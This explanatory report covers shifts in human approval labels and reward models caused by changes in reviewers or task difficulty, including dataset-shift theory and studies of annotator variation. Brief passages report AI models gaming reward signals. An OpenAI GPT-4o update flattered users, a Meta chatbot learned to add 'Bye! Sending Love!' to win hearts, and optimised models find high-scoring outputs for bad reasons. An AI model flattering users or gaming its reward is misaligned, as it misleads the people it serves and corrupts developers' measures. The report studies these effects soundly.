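# Shifts in human approval labels when reviewers or task difficulty change but quality does not

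## Approval labels, reward models and kinds of distribution shift

AI developers collect judgments of their models' outputs from reviewers, who may be paid annotators or ordinary users. Each recorded judgment is a preference label, which may be an approval or rejection, a rating, or a choice between two outputs. Developers treat the approval rate, the share of outputs in a batch that reviewers approve, as a sign of the model's quality. They also train other models on the labels, so a change in how people judge can affect how the finished product behaves.

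Suppose the approval rate falls from 80% to 70% in a month. The model may have got worse, perhaps because an update damaged it. The firm that supplies the reviewers may have brought in stricter people, or users may have begun to send harder tasks, on which any model would fail more often. Any of these changes, or a combination of them, could produce the same drop.

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) found a regular weekly pattern in how often programmers accepted suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. Users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends, 23% outside office hours on weekdays and 21.2% during office hours. Presumably the model itself was no better at weekends. Either different people were programming then, or people were working on different things, such as personal projects for which code is easier to suggest. To distinguish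 between these explanations, the researchers predicted each user's acceptance rate in a given part of the week from the hours that user normally kept. Users who normally worked only on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions on the rare weekends when they did write code. This is the opposite of the overall pattern, so the weekend itself is very unlikely to raise the rate. The higher rate seems to come from the people who habitually program at weekends.

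### How developers collect preference labels

The simplest label is a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single output. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, Lambert also describes ratings from 1 to 5, but reports that developers mostly train on comparisons. In a comparison, the reviewer sees two outputs for the same task and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. A 5-point scale allows a tie, while an 8-point scale forces a choice because it has no midpoint. Developers commonly discard the grades before training and keep only which output the reviewer preferred.

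One such comparison comes from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, and the label records only that preference. Lambert points out that the winner of a comparison is often only better than the alternative, and both answers may be wrong. An approval rate based on comparisons is therefore the share that a model wins against a stated opponent, and it can rise because the opponent got weaker.

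Paid labels usually arrive in weekly batches. In Lambert's account, a typical contract runs for six weeks. The first few weeks are spent settling the goals and the method, and buyers expect to discard more of the data from this period. The same supplier may therefore give its reviewers different instructions in week one and week five. That difference could change approval even if the model and the reviewer pool (the set of reviewers behind a batch, with each one's share of the labels) stayed the same.

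Labels from users are cheaper and far more numerous, but they depend heavily on context. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used as labels the heart emojis that people attach to messages from Meta's chatbot. About 0.1% of messages receive one. Hearts are concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and emotional conversation, and people often use them to say goodbye. An unchanged model would probably receive fewer hearts in a month with more coding questions and fewer goodbyes.

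Code editors collect a less detailed signal, since the programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a feature of the Cursor editor that handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from this signal. Their new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and had a 28% higher accept rate. If users made the same number of requests under both models, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the gain in the rate came from withholding suggestions that users were likely to reject. Programmers may well prefer this, but the two accept rates were measured over different sets of situations.

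### From labels to a reward model

Training a language model takes far more feedback than people can supply, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would say. It takes a task and an output and returns a single number, the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes how developers usually build one. They take a pretrained language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs one number.

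Converting scores to labels requires a function that turns any number into a probability. The standard choice is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which equals one half at z = 0 and approaches 0 as z falls and 1 as z rises. The number z is the log-odds of the event. An approval rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so σ(1.39) = 0.80. At 70% the log-odds are 0.85, so the drop from 80% to 70% in the opening case is a drop of 0.54 in log-odds.

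For comparisons, developers mostly use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that one output beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(first wins) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here x is the task, y₁ and y₂ are the outputs, and r is the reward model's score. Training adjusts the reward model to make the reviewers' labels as probable as possible. Suppose it scores the first output one point higher than the second, which implies a 73% chance that the reviewer will choose the first. If the reviewer chose the first, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the reviewer chose the second, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other. Over many thousands of comparisons, training produces scores that reproduce the reviewers' choices on average.

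Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 5 to the score of every output for one task changes none of the predicted choices. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) states the general property that the labels determine the reward only up to an additive term, which may differ from prompt to prompt.

Approve-or-reject labels need a different loss because there is no second output whose score can be subtracted. Han and colleagues trained a classifier on 1 million examples, each with up to ten turns of earlier conversation, to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used it alongside a helpfulness reward model trained on annotators' comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. One product can therefore use both kinds of label, but a change in reviewers or tasks affects them differently.

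Once a reward model exists, the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the form that Liu and colleagues give, the language model π maximises

E[r(x,y)] − τ·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty for moving away from the model as it stood before this stage, π_ref. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities are, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, a language model tends to find outputs that score well for bad reasons. This can happen even with the penalty. When Han and colleagues gave the heart model more weight, hearts rose by 28% in a live test, but heavy optimisation also taught the model to close with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!".

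Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, fits the language model directly to the comparisons and still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues turn acceptances directly into reward. In their simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing none, so showing a suggestion raises the expected reward exactly when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. If users became stricter in general, more suggestions would fall below that threshold, and the same reward rule would lead the model to show fewer of them.

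Developers also use approval to decide what to release, which can go wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that added a reward signal from users' thumbs up and thumbs down. In small trials, users seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released it. The model flattered people and encouraged impulsive actions, so OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. User approval had favoured the update, though it was worse by the company's own standard. Whether approval or that standard should count as quality is open to dispute, but the mathematics requires a fixed definition.

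### Notation for severity, decisiveness and task difficulty

Take q(x,y) to be the quality of output y for task x by some fixed standard. For a single output, the probability of approval is

P(approve) = σ(b·q(x,y) − s − h)

and for a comparison it is

P(first wins) = σ(b·[q(x,y₁) − q(x,y₂)])

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| q(x,y) | Output quality | How good output y is for task x by a fixed standard |
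| b | Decisiveness | How strongly a reviewer's judgments respond to a given difference in quality |
| s | Severity | How much a reviewer lowers the log-odds of approval for every output alike |
| h | Task offset | How much a task lowers the log-odds of approval for outputs of equal quality |

Severity and decisiveness are properties of the reviewer, while the task offset h is a property of the task. Model capability is the output quality that a model achieves on a fixed set of tasks. A model with unchanged capability can still produce worse outputs in April than in March if April's tasks were harder. Hard tasks can lower approval in two ways, by lowering output quality q and by raising h. The offset h covers only the difference in approval that remains when the outputs are equally good, for instance when reviewers hold answers to difficult questions to a higher standard.

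The opening case has no answer as it stands, because one observed approval rate cannot determine four unknowns. If b = 1, q = 2, s = 0.3 and h = 0.3, the log-odds of approval are 1.4, which is 80%. Any one of four changes would reduce the log-odds to 0.86 and approval to 70%: lowering q to 1.46, raising s to 0.84, raising h to 0.84, or lowering b to 0.73, which means reviewers respond less to quality. A real batch is harder still to interpret, because its approval rate averages σ over many reviewers and tasks, and that average can change when only their proportions change.

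The second formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a reviewer term, b. The difference in brackets is the quality gap. If the gap is 1, a reviewer with b = 1 picks the better output 73% of the time, one with b = 2 picks it 88% of the time, and one with b = 0 picks it 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues write the same term as β and describe it as a measure of a reviewer's reliability or expertise. They also note that its main weakness is using one number per reviewer, when a person may judge some kinds of task well and others badly. A lawyer who compares contracts very consistently may be close to guessing about Python. The model can allow for this by letting b depend on the task, but then there are many more numbers to estimate.

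### Label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Machine learning has terms for data that change over time, but they apply to preference labels only with some care. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) found that researchers used one name for different things and different names for the same thing, and it proposed definitions that later work has largely followed. Dataset shift is any change in the joint distribution of inputs and their labels. The kinds of shift differ in which part of that distribution changes and which part stays the same.

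Label shift, also known as prior probability shift, is a change in P(label) while P(input | label) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. In its training data, 0.1% of patients have the disease. During an outbreak that share rises steeply, but the lungs of a patient with pneumonia look the same as before.

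Covariate shift is a change in P(input) while P(label | input) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input.) The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it in cartoons, where what makes something a cat is still the same.

In concept shift, P(label | input) changes. The same chapter gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, which vary by region. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also require P(input) to stay fixed. They have a residual category for cases where both change, which they considered impossible to solve. For preference labels, the looser definition, which counts any change in P(label | input), is more practical because tasks seldom stay the same while reviewers change.

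"Label distribution shift" is often used to mean only that the proportions of the labels have changed. A fall in approval from 80% to 70% fits that loose sense whatever caused it, but it is not necessarily label shift in the strict sense. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out that, for labels in general, not every change in P(label) is prior probability shift, and that the proportions can also change under covariate shift.

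A harder mix of tasks illustrates the difference between covariate shift and label shift. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of outputs on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones. In March, two-thirds of the tasks are easy and overall approval is 80%. In April, only a third are easy and approval falls to 70%, although nothing has changed within either kind of task. This is covariate shift, because the distribution of inputs changed but P(label | input) did not. Label shift would require the approved outputs to have the same mix of easy and hard tasks in both months, but easy tasks supply 75% of them in March (0.60 out of 0.80) and 43% in April (0.30 out of 0.70).

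Strict label shift could also produce the fall in approval to 70%. Easy tasks would still have to make up 75% of approvals and 33% of rejections. Their share of all tasks would therefore fall from 67% to 62.5%, and approval would fall to 84% on easy tasks and 47% on hard ones. A rise of 0.54 in every reviewer's severity would give the same two approval rates, so approval within each kind of task cannot distinguish the two cases. They differ in the mix of tasks, which stays two-thirds easy when only severity rises.

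Strict label shift is unlikely here because of the direction of cause and effect. It is a natural assumption when the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, and Moreno-Torres and colleagues confine it to such problems. Preference labels work the other way, because a reviewer reads a finished output and then decides whether to approve it. Corrections that assume label shift therefore rely on an assumption that usually fails when reviewers or tasks change.

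Developers can still create label shift by resampling. Hearts were so rare in Meta's data that Han and colleagues repeated the positive examples until they made up 10% of the training set, against 0.1% of real messages. If they chose the repeats at random, only the share of messages with hearts changed, not what those messages were like. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, give this sort of resampling as an example of label shift, along with the formula for adjusting predictions to it. With two labels, the formula changes the odds for every input by the same factor, here about 111. The outputs of a classifier trained on the resampled data will therefore be far too high if read as probabilities, but its ranking of messages need not suffer.

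### Why the kind of shift depends on what developers record

A change in the reviewer pool is harder to classify than a change in the mix of tasks. Suppose lenient reviewers approve 90% of a fixed set of outputs and strict reviewers approve 60%. If the lenient reviewers' share of the work falls from two-thirds to one-third, approval drops from 80% to 70%, as before. If the dataset records each reviewer's identity and the input includes it, this is covariate shift, because each kind of reviewer behaves as in March but strict reviewers do more of the work. If identity was not recorded, the input is only the task and the output. The same input now has a 70% chance of approval instead of 80%, which is concept shift.

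The change in reviewers is not label shift, whether or not the reviewer's identity counts as part of the input. If identity is included, label shift would keep the lenient reviewers' share of approvals constant, but that share falls from 75% to 43%, by the same calculation as for the tasks. If identity is left out, the inputs are only the outputs under review, which are the same in both months. Under label shift they would have to change, because a larger share of rejections would bring in more of the inputs associated with rejection. González and colleagues note that the only exception is a problem in which the inputs carry no information about the label.

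Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, gives the general result behind this. Label shift still holds when part of the input is dropped, but covariate shift is guaranteed to hold only if the remaining part is "sufficient", meaning that the dropped part would have added nothing to a prediction of the label. Dropping reviewer identity is therefore safe when all reviewers judge alike. The result also applies to tasks. If a team files each task under a broad heading such as "coding" and discards the prompt, approval within that heading will fall when the coding tasks get harder. In the team's records, this will look like concept shift, as though the reviewers had changed how they judge.

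Recording the reviewer's identity as part of the input does not always help. If none of the April reviewers labeled in March, the March labels contain no information about how they judge. The change is still covariate shift, but the standard correction is of little use because it gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones, and there are none. Other changes in judging are not covariate shift even when identity is recorded. If the same reviewers return with stricter guidelines or grow tired, P(label | input) itself changes.

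A real change in the model can count as covariate shift or concept shift, depending on what is treated as the input. If the input is the task together with the output, a worse model causes covariate shift, as a harder mix of tasks does, because reviewers see worse outputs but judge each one as they would have before. If the input is the task alone, a worse model causes concept shift, as an unrecorded change of reviewers does, because outputs for the same task are now less likely to be approved. So a team that correctly identifies the kind of shift behind its ten-point fall in approval may still not know whether the model got worse.

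In practice, several kinds of shift tend to occur at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tests reward models on preference datasets other than the ones they were trained on. One of these, HelpSteer3, has considerably longer prompts than Anthropic's helpfulness data. It also has graded labels from several annotators, whereas the labels in another, UltraFeedback, come from GPT-4. Tasks, response styles and ways of judging change together from one dataset to the next, so the paper does not attribute the loss of accuracy to any one of them. A company that starts using a new supplier of reviewers and a new set of tasks in the same week will have the same trouble explaining a change in its approval rate.

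## What "no change in quality" means

"No change in quality" can mean either that the outputs are as good as before or that the model is as capable as before. Suppose a model's outputs have an average quality of 2 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones. If the share of easy tasks falls from two-thirds in March to one-third in April, average output quality falls from 1.5 to 1.0. The model is still as capable, since it would average 1.25 in both months on a fixed set with equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. If b = 1 and s + h = 0.6 for every label, approval falls from 69% to 58%, and reviewers are right to approve less because the outputs they see are worse on average.

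Conversely, an update may damage a model in a month when users send easier tasks, and the average output may look as good as before. Someone deciding whether to undo the update needs to know whether capability fell, while a customer with hard tasks cares about the outputs. Capability also depends on which tasks are in the fixed set. A model that improves at code and gets worse at writing letters could score higher, lower or the same, depending on how many of each task the set contains.

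In the earlier example, approval of a fixed set of outputs fell from 80% to 70% because strict reviewers did more of the work in April. The outputs didn't change, so their quality didn't either, provided that q(x,y) doesn't depend on who is reviewing. But if "good" just means "good in the eyes of the current reviewers", the same outputs became worse in April.

### The argument that a pool effect is an error

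Most people would disagree with that conclusion. They would argue that an output has the same quality whoever reviews it, and that some reviewers judge it too harshly and others too kindly. On this view, a change in approval that comes from the reviewers is an error, and developers should remove it, for instance with a statistical model that subtracts each reviewer's severity.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give this view a formal statement borrowed from survey research. The chance that reviewer i labels item j correctly on occasion t depends on the sum

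μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j stands for the item's one true label, β_j for its difficulty, ρ_i for the reviewer's stable tendencies and σ_ijt for passing influences such as tiredness. If a reviewer with no medical knowledge repeatedly marks a true claim about vitamin D as false, that error falls under ρ_i. This term resembles severity, s, but it changes the chance of a correct label rather than the chance of approval.

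They then relax the first premise by giving each reviewer their own true label, μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is a stable difference in what reviewer i takes the right label to be. For example, one person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, though neither is being careless. In an ordinary batch of labels, a reviewer with a harsh bias looks the same as one who sincerely holds a higher standard, because both reject more. Subtracting severity to correct for the bias therefore also removes sincere differences of opinion.

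To see which picture fits better, Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a dataset in which four people judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained why. Two months later, the same four assessed everyone's answers and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were.

When "error" meant departing from the consensus, error rates varied more across items than across reviewers, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in log-odds. When it meant rejecting one's own earlier answer, they varied widely across reviewers (1.19) and hardly at all across items (0.05). The second measure partly reflects how readily people reject their own answers, so the reversal is less impressive than it looks.

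A further test examined who accepted whose answers. The judges differed in strictness (1.08), and the items differed in how acceptable their answers were (0.97). Particular pairs of people also accepted each other's answers more or less often than strictness alone would predict (0.48). One severity number per person can account for the differences in strictness but not those between pairs.

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better, but their numbers seem to support a weaker claim. By their own criterion, differences between the people who wrote the answers, and between pairs, should far exceed differences between items, but both were smaller than the differences between items. The largest component was strictness, which a defender of the error view would call bias. They also accept that two people may agree because they share a bad shortcut. The study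 tested four people on logical inference, which is a different task from judging whether a chatbot's reply is good.

### Disagreement as information

For many tasks, perspectivists reject the premise of a single true label. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes how they treat disagreement as a valuable source of information, whereas earlier researchers tried to minimise it.

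Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible. Plank avoids "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right, and reserves "error" for mistakes such as slips of attention. On this account, some questions have one answer, such as what the capital of Italy is, but whether a comment is toxic often has no single answer. Plank acknowledges that telling errors from real variation remains an open problem, which makes it harder for a team to work out why its approval rate fell.

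Forcing a single answer can create contradictions. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, imagine two posts that contain the same phrase. Most reviewers of the first post find the phrase offensive, while most reviewers of the second do not. A majority vote then labels only the first post as hate speech, purely because of who reviewed each one.

Their alternative was a model with shared layers and a separate output for each reviewer, which predicts every reviewer's label and then takes a vote. They tested it on hate speech in 27,665 social media posts, with 18 reviewers, and on six emotions in Reddit posts, with 82 reviewers. Across the seven yes-or-no tasks, it matched or outperformed a model trained on majority labels. This shows that keeping reviewers separate need not reduce accuracy in predicting the majority label, but it doesn't show whether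 the majority was right.

In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) make the choice of reviewers explicit. Their system models each reviewer. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women, and the system predicts how people with those characteristics would vote. The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries for judging toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members in the original dataset. These juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments.

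This is a deliberate pool effect. The comments were the same, and Gordon and colleagues would not call either set of verdicts the biased one. They think a developer has to choose whose judgment counts, and that a developer who takes a majority vote makes that choice implicitly.

Perspectivism has a weakness, however. If every stable difference between reviewers is information, so is one reviewer's habit of approving everything to finish early. Plank's category of error covers slips of attention, but consistent carelessness is much harder to tell from a lenient standard.

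### Quality as what a population would prefer

A developer training a single model still has to combine the labels. One option is to define quality as what a specified population would prefer. Quality then depends on that population rather than on any particular reviewer.

Suppose, as before, that lenient reviewers approve 90% of a fixed set of outputs and strict reviewers approve 60%. If the target population of reviewers is half lenient and half strict, the correct approval rate is 75%. March's 80% was five points too high, and April's 70% was five points too low. The fall is a sampling error, and we can correct it by weighting the sample to match the population, without deciding whether the strict or the lenient reviewers are right.

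*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that reviewers can play. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have the authority to settle a question, as a small legislature would.

Developers have not agreed on the reviewer's role. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they screened for reviewers who agreed with them. That same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let reviewers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. A strict reviewer would have been a mistake in OpenAI's project but quite possibly a useful source of evidence in Anthropic's.

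The population view corresponds to Coyne's evidence about a community. It requires a representative sample, so reviewers should not be removed for disagreeing with the designers. Coyne adds that developers should keep the percentage who approve instead of reducing it to a yes or no. On the authority view, if a properly chosen pool has the standing to decide what is acceptable, a new pool that votes differently has changed the rule, and the shift in labels is not an error to correct.

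The population view requires the developer to choose a population, which could be current users, all adults in a country or people affected by the outputs. The developer must also choose whether the standard is that population's first reaction or its view on reflection. Many users who liked the flattering GPT-4o update might have judged it differently after a week. A population's approval also can't make a false statement true, so Coyne limits this approach to matters that a community's beliefs settle, such as what counts as offensive.

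### Labels that express no settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels don't record an opinion of any kind. Every view so far has assumed that they do. The paper starts from public opinion research from the 1960s, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave more or less unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative.

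Ghafouri and colleagues call such a response a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, and from a measurement artifact, which comes from a confusing task or an inattentive reviewer. Only the fourth category, genuine preferences, is what the developer thought it was collecting.

In this report's notation, a non-attitude is a label with decisiveness b = 0, so quality has no effect on it. Suppose reviewers approve half of the outputs they have no opinion about and 87.5% of the rest. Approval is 80% when non-attitudes make up 20% of labels and falls to 70% when they make up 47%, even though output quality and reviewer strictness have not changed.

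For evidence, they looked for cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical prompts, or the responses to them, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold covers 43,933 pairs and finds 55% inconsistent, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two results. A bigger problem is that the pairs were matched by prompt, and only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs also had identical responses. In the others, the person may have liked one answer better, which is what PRISM's ratings were meant to record.

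The best evidence is the 44 cases that remained after Ghafouri and colleagues required the same prompt, the same response and the same model. The scores still differed by 35 points on average. They classified these cases by hand:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
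| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the user's question scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

These percentages don't estimate how common non-attitudes are, because every case was chosen for its inconsistency. The categories also depend heavily on the content. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that another researcher might sort the borderline cases differently.

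PluriHarms gives cleaner evidence about wording because it includes three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In 17% of 281 comparisons, the same person's harm scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average score from everyone who rated that pair fell from 80 to 65. Three pairs is a very small sample, but a drop of that size from rewording alone is worrying.

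Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent reviewers flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To measure inconsistency, they divided the variance of each person's scores within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of random sets of that person's scores. They split the reviewers at the median of this ratio, then repeatedly drew five reviewers per prompt and classified the prompt as harmful or not by majority, with 50 as the cutoff.

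In the appendix, 17 prompts flip when only the more consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the less consistent half does. Together these would be 18.6% of about 150 prompts, in which case filtering out the less consistent half flips only about 11%. According to the paper, filtering also shifts mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by about half as much.

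It is also not entirely clear what the ratio measures. A person who scores every self-harm prompt near 100 will look more consistent than someone who separates mild requests from severe ones, though the second person may be the better judge.

The more consistent half of reviewers rated prompts as more harmful, so filtering for consistency made the pool stricter, even though such a filter sounds neutral. A company that introduced one could see its safety ratings change even if the content being rated did not. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

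Reviewers can have stable habits even when their scores are unstable. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to tell which of the four VariErr reviewers had produced a given label and explanation. It was right 57.3% of the time from a single example, against 25% by chance, and 96.4% of the time from groups of 50. Some of this accuracy probably comes from writing style, since one reviewer wrote longer explanations than the rest, but the reviewers also differed in how often they used each label. A reviewer whose individual scores are erratic can still be reliably severe on average, which is enough to move a pool's approval rate.

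### A wrong dose, a tone of voice and a political answer

The four views differ most clearly on particular cases, such as when a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, answers in an excited tone, or takes a side on a contested political question.

| View | Wrong dose | Excited tone | Contested political answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool effects are errors | Approving it is a mistake | Needs a house style to judge against | Needs a correct answer, which may not exist |
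| Disagreement is information | Approving it is still a mistake | Record who likes it | Keep the split and choose whose view counts |
| Quality is a population's preference | Popularity doesn't make it right | Measure the share of target users who like it | Measure the share of a representative sample |
| Many labels express no settled preference | The fact is fixed, but scores may not track it | Ask again later | Reword the question and ask again |

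The correct dose is a matter of fact, but having a factual answer doesn't guarantee that a question will get stable scores. One PRISM user gave the same accurate answer about burying a geocache scores of 89 and 15.

Coyne would mostly let the designers decide on tone, because it is their product and outsiders have no right to a say. That seems too quick, since the trouble with the GPT-4o update was partly its tone.

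Coyne favours giving a representative group authority over political answers, such as whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks the public should have a say in whether the model answers.

A reply about that election could be accurate, smug and unwelcome to half the country. A single thumbs-down doesn't show which of these the reviewer minded, and the right response to a change of reviewers depends on which it was. Coyne therefore recommends collecting a separate label for each quality, at some extra cost.

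### The definition used from here on

From here on, quality means how well an output meets a standard fixed in advance, and anyone who claims that quality hasn't changed must state that standard. It could be a set of expert answers, a written rubric or the preferences of a target population. Anyone using a population's preferences should also say who belongs to the population, what they were asked and when. Then q(x,y) could be the log-odds that a randomly chosen member would approve the output.

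Output quality is unchanged if the average of q over the batch stays the same. Capability is unchanged if the average stays the same on a fixed set of tasks. When new reviewers judge the same outputs, both are unchanged by definition, even if approval changes. If the standard for quality is a list of correct doses, any resulting change in approval is error. If the standard is a population's preference, the error is the difference between the reviewer pool's approval rate and the population's.

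The definition doesn't settle which standard is best, so a developer could pick one that favors its model, though it would have to pick before seeing the labels. If users in general become stricter by April, the March outputs are still as good as they were by March's standard. The developer may well want to adopt April's standard, but it would then have to rescore the March outputs before comparing the two months.

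## How a change of reviewers moves approval

Reviewers who judge the same outputs can differ in how strict they are, how strongly they respond to differences in quality, which criteria matter most to them, and how accurately they read the outputs. All four differences can change an approval rate, and all except strictness can also change a model's win rate in comparisons.

### Severity, decisiveness, criteria and accuracy

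A rise of 0.54 in reviewer severity lowers approval from 80% to 70%, as in the opening case. The same rise lowers 50% approval to 37%, but 95% approval only to 92%, so a stricter pool of reviewers most affects a model whose outputs are borderline. Severity doesn't affect comparisons between two outputs, because a reviewer who is hard on every output is equally hard on both. Developers therefore can't estimate a reviewer's severity from comparisons alone.

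Lower decisiveness can raise or lower approval. Suppose half the outputs in a batch have a quality of 1.39 and half have −1.39, with s and h at zero. Reviewers with b = 1 approve 80% of the good outputs and 20% of the bad ones, while reviewers with b = 0.5 approve 67% and 33%. Both pools approve 50% of the batch overall, but if every output were good, the b = 1 pool would approve 80% and the b = 0.5 pool 67%. In comparisons, a less decisive pool brings the win rate closer to 50%.

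If the form allows ties, unsure reviewers can mark a tie instead of guessing. Suppose one pool never marks ties and prefers model A to model B 75% of the time. Another pool has the same tastes but marks 20% of pairs as ties, choosing A in 60% and B in 20%. A's win rate in the second pool is 60% if the developer counts ties as losses, 70% if they count as half a win, and 75% if they are excluded.

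Approval can also shift because reviewers use the middle of a rating scale differently. One reviewer might score five outputs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5, while a more cautious one scores them 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. They broadly agree on the order, but if a 4 or higher counts as approval, the first approves three outputs and the second approves two.

Much of the disagreement between reviewers is about whether to call a tie. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and the other picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well. Groups of people doing the same task also differ in how often they call ties. *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024) repeated a published comparison of texts for fluency, and the new participants chose "equal fluency" less often than the original ones.

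Differences in how reviewers weight criteria can reverse which output they prefer. Suppose output A scores 2 for correctness and 0 for warmth, while output B scores 1 for each. A reviewer who gives correctness a weight of 0.7 and warmth 0.3 sees a quality gap of 0.4 in A's favour and chooses A 60% of the time. A reviewer with the opposite weights chooses A only 40% of the time. Replacing the first reviewer with the second lowers A's approval rate from 80% to 65% but leaves B's at 73%, so a single severity number can't describe the change.

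Accuracy is how often a reviewer notices the features that determine quality. Suppose model A makes a factual error in 10% of its outputs and model B in 30%, and reviewers reject an output only if they spot an error. Reviewers who spot every error approve 90% of A's outputs and 70% of B's. Reviewers who spot half of the errors approve 95% and 85%. If reviewers instead compare one output from each model, and choose at random unless they spot an error in only one, A's win rate is 60% when they spot every error and 55% when they spot half. Less accurate reviewers can therefore raise both models' approval rates while shrinking the measured difference between them.

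### Crowd workers, teachers and trained writers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had two groups of reviewers rate the same 400 short stories. Reddit users wrote 200 of them, and GPT-2, a language model far weaker than today's, wrote the other 200 from the same prompts. One group was workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, with three workers rating each story. The other was three English teachers, who each rated all 400. Everyone scored grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability from 1 to 5.

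| Reviewers and display | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both stories together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The teachers scored the human stories higher than the crowd workers did and GPT-2's stories lower, so a fixed correction for strictness would not make the two groups' scores agree. On relevance, the teachers rated the human stories 1.28 points above GPT-2's, while the gap was at most 0.27 points among crowd workers who saw one story at a time.

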